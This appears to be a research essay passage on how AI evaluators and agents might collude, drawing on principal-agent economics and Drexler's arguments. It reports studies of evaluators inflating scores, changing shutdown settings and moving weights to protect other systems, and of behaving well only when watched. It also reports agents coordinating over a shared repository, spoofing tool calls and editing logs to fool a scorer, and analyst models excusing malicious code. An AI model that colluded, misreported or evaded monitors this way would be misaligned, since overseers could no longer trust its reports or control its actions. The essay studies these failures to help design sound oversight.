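Economists have modelled this problem in human organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) considers coalitions within a hierarchy. An agent works for a principal, such as a company's owner, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. If the agent and the supervisor form a coalition, the supervisor may make much less effort and pass on much less information.

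A simplified version gives a condition for honest reporting. Let *G* be what the agent gains if the supervisor hides some evidence, and *w* the reward the principal pays for reporting it. The agent will pay at most *G* for silence. Some of that value may get lost, since secret payments are awkward to make and a favour may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. Let *k* be the share that gets through, which is at most 1. The best possible bribe is then worth *k*·*G* to the supervisor, who has no reason to accept it if

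w ≥ k·G.

Suppose a builder would gain $10,000 (*G*) by hiding faulty wiring, and 60% of the value of any bribe reaches the inspector (*k* = 0.6). The largest bribe the builder would offer is worth $6,000 to the inspector, so the client has to offer at least that much for a report of the fault. If secret payments become harder and *k* falls to 0.2, a reward of $2,000 is enough. The client can also reduce *G*. If a later inspection would expose half of all cover-ups and cancel the builder's gain, the expected gain falls to $5,000, and with *k* at 0.6 a reward of $3,000 is enough.

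Adding inspectors also helps, provided any one of them can expose the fault. The builder then has to bribe all *n* inspectors, so if it splits the money equally, each bribe is worth only *k*·*G*/*n*. With three inspectors, a reward of $2,000 each is enough to make at least one of them report.

The value of *k* may change as the principal adjusts everything else. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort show that the cost of a secret deal can depend on how much is at stake and how accurate the supervision is. A principal who improves the supervision may therefore also change how easily the supervisor and the agent can make a deal.

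*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what it found from one who accepts payment to stop monitoring. An AI evaluator could collude in the second way by skimming a transcript and truthfully reporting that it found no problem. The verdict alone would not reveal this, but a record of which files the evaluator opened might.

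### When the evaluator wants the same result

An agent needs to bribe an evaluator only if their interests differ, and two copies of one model might have the same interests. An evaluator that values the agent's gain as much as its own will collude without a bribe, and will report the agent only if *w* is at least *G*.

| Inspectors in the wiring example | Reward each one needs |
|---|---|
| One, with separate interests | $6,000 |
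| Three, with separate interests | $2,000 |
| One who wants the builder to succeed | $10,000 |
| Three who want the builder to succeed | $10,000 |

The last row shows the main difference from human supervision. None of the copies requires a share of a bribe, so adding more does not lower the reward each one needs, and an auditor has no payment to trace.

An agent and an evaluator with the same weights do not necessarily have the same goals. If each copy pursues a high score on its own task, the evaluator may gain by exposing the agent. If both pursue the same outcome, such as the continued use of their model, either copy's success serves both. Instructions can also give the copies different goals, since a copy told to find misconduct usually pursues a different end from one told to repair a program.

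It is also unclear what would count as a reward for a model. Unlike a bonus, which a person can spend, a score affects a model only through training, and most evaluators are no longer scored once they are in use. For a language model, *w* is better understood as how strongly training has disposed it to report. A developer can estimate this from the model's behaviour but can't set it as precisely as an employer sets a bonus.

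Two models that take turns reviewing each other's code could conceivably collude, each approving the other's bad changes in return for the same treatment later. Having one model do only reviews would prevent this particular exchange.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers can get trustworthy answers from very capable systems without trusting any one of them. He would divide the work among many systems. Some propose plans, others look for faults, people choose between the plans with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the chosen ones, and further systems monitor the results. Drexler allows that each part might deceive people if it could, but he claims that developers can arrange the parts so that joint deception fails.

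He lists six conditions that make collusion harder. A single agent whose evaluator is a copy of itself meets few of them fully.

| Collusion is harder if | An agent and a copy that checks it |
|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | There are only two |
| One defector can spoil it | Yes, if someone acts on the evaluator's report |
| The systems differ in history and goals | They have the same training but different instructions |
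| Information flows through few channels | This depends on what the evaluator reads |
| Each system makes one decision and observes little | The evaluator may judge the same agent hundreds of times |
| The systems do not share knowledge of their situation | Both may know how developers commonly use evaluators |

Drexler expects developers to want most of these conditions anyway. Competing proposals improve the answers, varied critics catch more errors, and parts with few connections are easier to manage. This is convincing for the question-answering systems he mainly discusses, which can start fresh on each question. It is less convincing for agents that work for days, because users want them to remember earlier work, share tools and hand tasks to one another, all of which make collusion easier.

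His account of the incentives is also plausible. If people stop using any system they catch lying, a system that joins a deception has to rely on every other member to keep quiet. In a group of 20, that means 19 others, any of which might do better by telling the truth.

### Coordination without communication

That reasoning depends on the 20 systems making separate decisions. Suppose each has a 95% chance of staying silent about a harmful plan. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one will probably speak up. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that all of them stay silent is 95%. Correlated errors weaken a group of evaluators in the same way, though here the silence is a choice rather than an error.

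Copies of the same model could collude by staying silent without exchanging messages. An evaluator that recognises its own model's work might consider what it would want a copy to do in its position. If it decides to stay silent, another copy with the same weights and similar information will probably do the same. Different models could collude in a similar way if each could predict the others' decisions and all of them preferred the result of joint silence to the result of honest reporting.

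The usual objection to Drexler is that if several systems are much more capable than their developers and would all gain by cooperating, they will look for a way to do so and may find one that nobody has blocked. Limiting their communication channels would not be enough, because they could coordinate by predicting each other's behavior.

This is a good reason not to treat Drexler's conditions as a guarantee, but it does not show that collusion is inevitable. To collude, the systems would have to recognise the opportunity, predict one another accurately and value the joint result more than doing their assigned jobs. A developer can make each of these less likely. An evaluator too weak to reason about what other models will do could not coordinate in this way, although it might still be lenient for simpler reasons.

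### Whether opposed rewards prevent collusion

Debate has only two debaters, the smallest number that can collude, so it appears to be a poor fit for Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. But its rewards discourage collusion, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. If a debater ignores an opponent's lie that it could expose, it loses a debate it could have won, and training makes it less likely to do so again.

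This protection works only while the points outweigh everything else the debaters value. Suppose Bob gets 1 point for exposing a flaw in Alice's code and −1 for letting her win. If getting the flawed code into use is worth 3 points to both models, Bob gets 1 by exposing the flaw and −1 + 3 = 2 by staying silent. Silence is better for him whenever getting the code into use is worth more to him than the 2-point difference between winning and losing.

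The debaters could also take turns losing. If they are equally skilled, each would still average zero points over many debates, the same as if they competed. Training discourages this because Bob could still score more in any single debate by exposing Alice, but that pressure stops when training ends.

Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same weights, which keeps them evenly matched but also makes them more likely to share any goal beyond winning. An evaluator outside a debate usually has no opponent whose loss benefits it. At best, developers reward it for accurate verdicts, which gives it a reason to report misconduct only if someone later establishes the right verdict.

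### Evaluators that protect other models

In 2026 experiments by Potter and colleagues, some models misreported to protect another AI system, even without being offered anything. The researchers gave a model a routine task, such as scoring 20 of another system's outputs. A low score would lead to the other system's shutdown, and the researchers had chosen outputs that deserved a low score. Some models inflated the score. In other scenarios, some changed the setting that allowed the shutdown or moved the other system's weights to a different server.

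Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all." Some critics graded accurately when they thought people were monitoring them but altered the scores when they thought nobody was. This behaviour is therefore hard to find by testing an evaluator openly.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models from five developers, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The relationship was a record of how well the critic and the other system had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Critics favoured the other system even when the record was poor, and generally favoured it more when the record was good. The size of the effect is less certain, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5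 came within 10 percentage points of the original results, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

The behaviour does not seem to be loyalty among AIs. Replacing the other system with a human employee who would lose their job made no significant difference to how protective the critics were. Reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both results. The other system also made no request and offered nothing in return, so the two had no agreement.

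The researchers had a model classify the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the runs with misconduct, Kimi had noted the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. Some Claude models openly refused to do the task, which is inconvenient but much safer than giving a false score, because the developer can see the refusal.

In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect the other system more, although the rate did not fall steadily with size. The researchers suggest that small models may do this without malice. A model too weak to plan a deception may therefore still give misleading scores. In the small model OLMo-3-7B, later training hardly changed the total amount of misconduct but changed its form. The rate of moving weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tested only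 for moved weights would wrongly conclude that the training had largely worked.

In these scenarios, the critic had information about the consequences of its score and how its past interactions with the other system had gone. An evaluator can judge an agent's action without either. Withholding this information is an easy precaution, though nobody has shown how much it would reduce the effect.

### The message board

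The Hugging Face attack is evidence of coordination on a much larger scale, but among agents rather than between an agent and its evaluator. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

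Each agent ran in an isolated environment, but all of them could install programs from the same internal repository, which became their communication channel. One agent found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It had concluded that its hacking exercise was impossible, so it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

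The agents tried to fool the program that scored their exercises. They soon learned to generate the secret code that would prove success, but they expected a model to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained improperly. Hundreds of them looked for ways to change the target, the transcripts or the scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 7% of the transcripts contained "spoofed" tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. METR found only small tests of this technique.

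The agents coordinated to deceive an evaluator model they had imagined. OpenAI was not running one, and the agents could have submitted the code and passed. The incident therefore provides no evidence that a real evaluator colluded with them.

The attack is relevant to Drexler's conditions because the large number of agents did not prevent cooperation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters sought out those with little left to lose, including some that believed the scorer would reject them anyway.

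However, the conditions for cooperation were unusually good. One agent's success did not hurt the others, and a general way to cheat would have helped them all. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they also had similar training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of that training. The case therefore did not test whether a diverse group with opposed goals would cooperate. But the two models did cooperate, so cooperation did not require identical weights.

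A passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. An agent that only refuses leaves the others free to continue, whereas a defector in Drexler's scheme disrupts the collusion by reporting it to somebody who can stop it.

The messages also suggest why copies might be able to communicate in ways that outsiders find hard to follow. Agents often seemed to understand very short messages immediately, even when these contained too little context to make sense alone. METR suggests that the agents may have had shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Shared context is weaker than a secret code, because people could still find the messages and work out much of their meaning. OpenAI's tests of Astra found no sign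 that it could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, but those tests did not involve a second model trying to read a hidden message.

### Analysts that took the agents' side

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

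In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The first GPT-5.6 Sol analyst did not clearly label this as malicious and deceptive. A second analyst's review described the first analyst's concern as possibly overstated, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

All three explanations of a lenient verdict remain possible here. Both analysts may have misunderstood who had the authority to approve the action, they may have accepted the agent's framing because they read a long account of its reasoning, or they may have wanted to protect the agent. METR saw no analyst clearly lying but could not rule out deliberate deception, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The first two explanations need fewer assumptions, since the analysts also made plain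 errors that helped nobody, such as overlooking a large amount of data.

Giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer could help narrow down why GPT-5.6 Sol excused the submission. If the second model described the submission as malicious, a loss of independence between GPT-5.6 Sol and the agents would seem more likely, though this would not show intent. If the second model also excused it, the cause might be the transcripts' framing or a mistake that both models tend to make.

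The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms of access "extremely restrictive". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

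### What developers can change

Using another developer's model as the evaluator makes it less likely that the agent and evaluator share a goal or reach the same decision because they are copies. It does not remove attitudes or blind spots common to many developers' models. The replication found critics that protected other systems among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so replacing one of these with another might not help.

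Limiting the channels between agent and evaluator can prevent bargaining, joint planning and exchanges of favours. The developer has to consider every system that both can reach, including those not meant to carry messages. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the repository and erased an earlier message board, but agents were communicating through the new repository by 8 July. They also passed information through other parts of the repository and outside services.

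The agent always has one channel to the evaluator, because the evaluator has to read something about what the agent did. Removing the agent's explanations, as auto mode does, narrows this channel but does not close it. If the agent and evaluator are copies of the same model and would make the same choice without communicating, closing every other channel would not stop them from colluding.

Rewards for reporting address the difference between *w* and *k*·*G* most directly, but they can produce false alarms. Suppose training gives an evaluator 6 points for each correct report and takes away 1 for each incorrect one. Reporting then raises its expected score whenever the chance of misconduct is above 1/7, about 14%. To make it report only when misconduct is more likely than not, the developer has to make the penalty as large as the reward.

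Rewarding the evaluator for correct reports also requires developers to find out which reports were correct. They can do this for planted misconduct and for actions that leave clear evidence, so the evaluator learns to report those. This training may not extend to cases nobody can check, where collusion would be safest for the evaluator. Rewards also can't make the evaluator report a danger it has failed to recognise.

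Fixed rules and network logs avoid the problem of an evaluator's motives, because a program that checks commands against a list has none. The rules and logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. Agents on the message board tried to edit their own logs and later obtained administrator access to the shared repository, so developers who rely on logs need to keep them on systems that neither the agent nor the evaluator can change.
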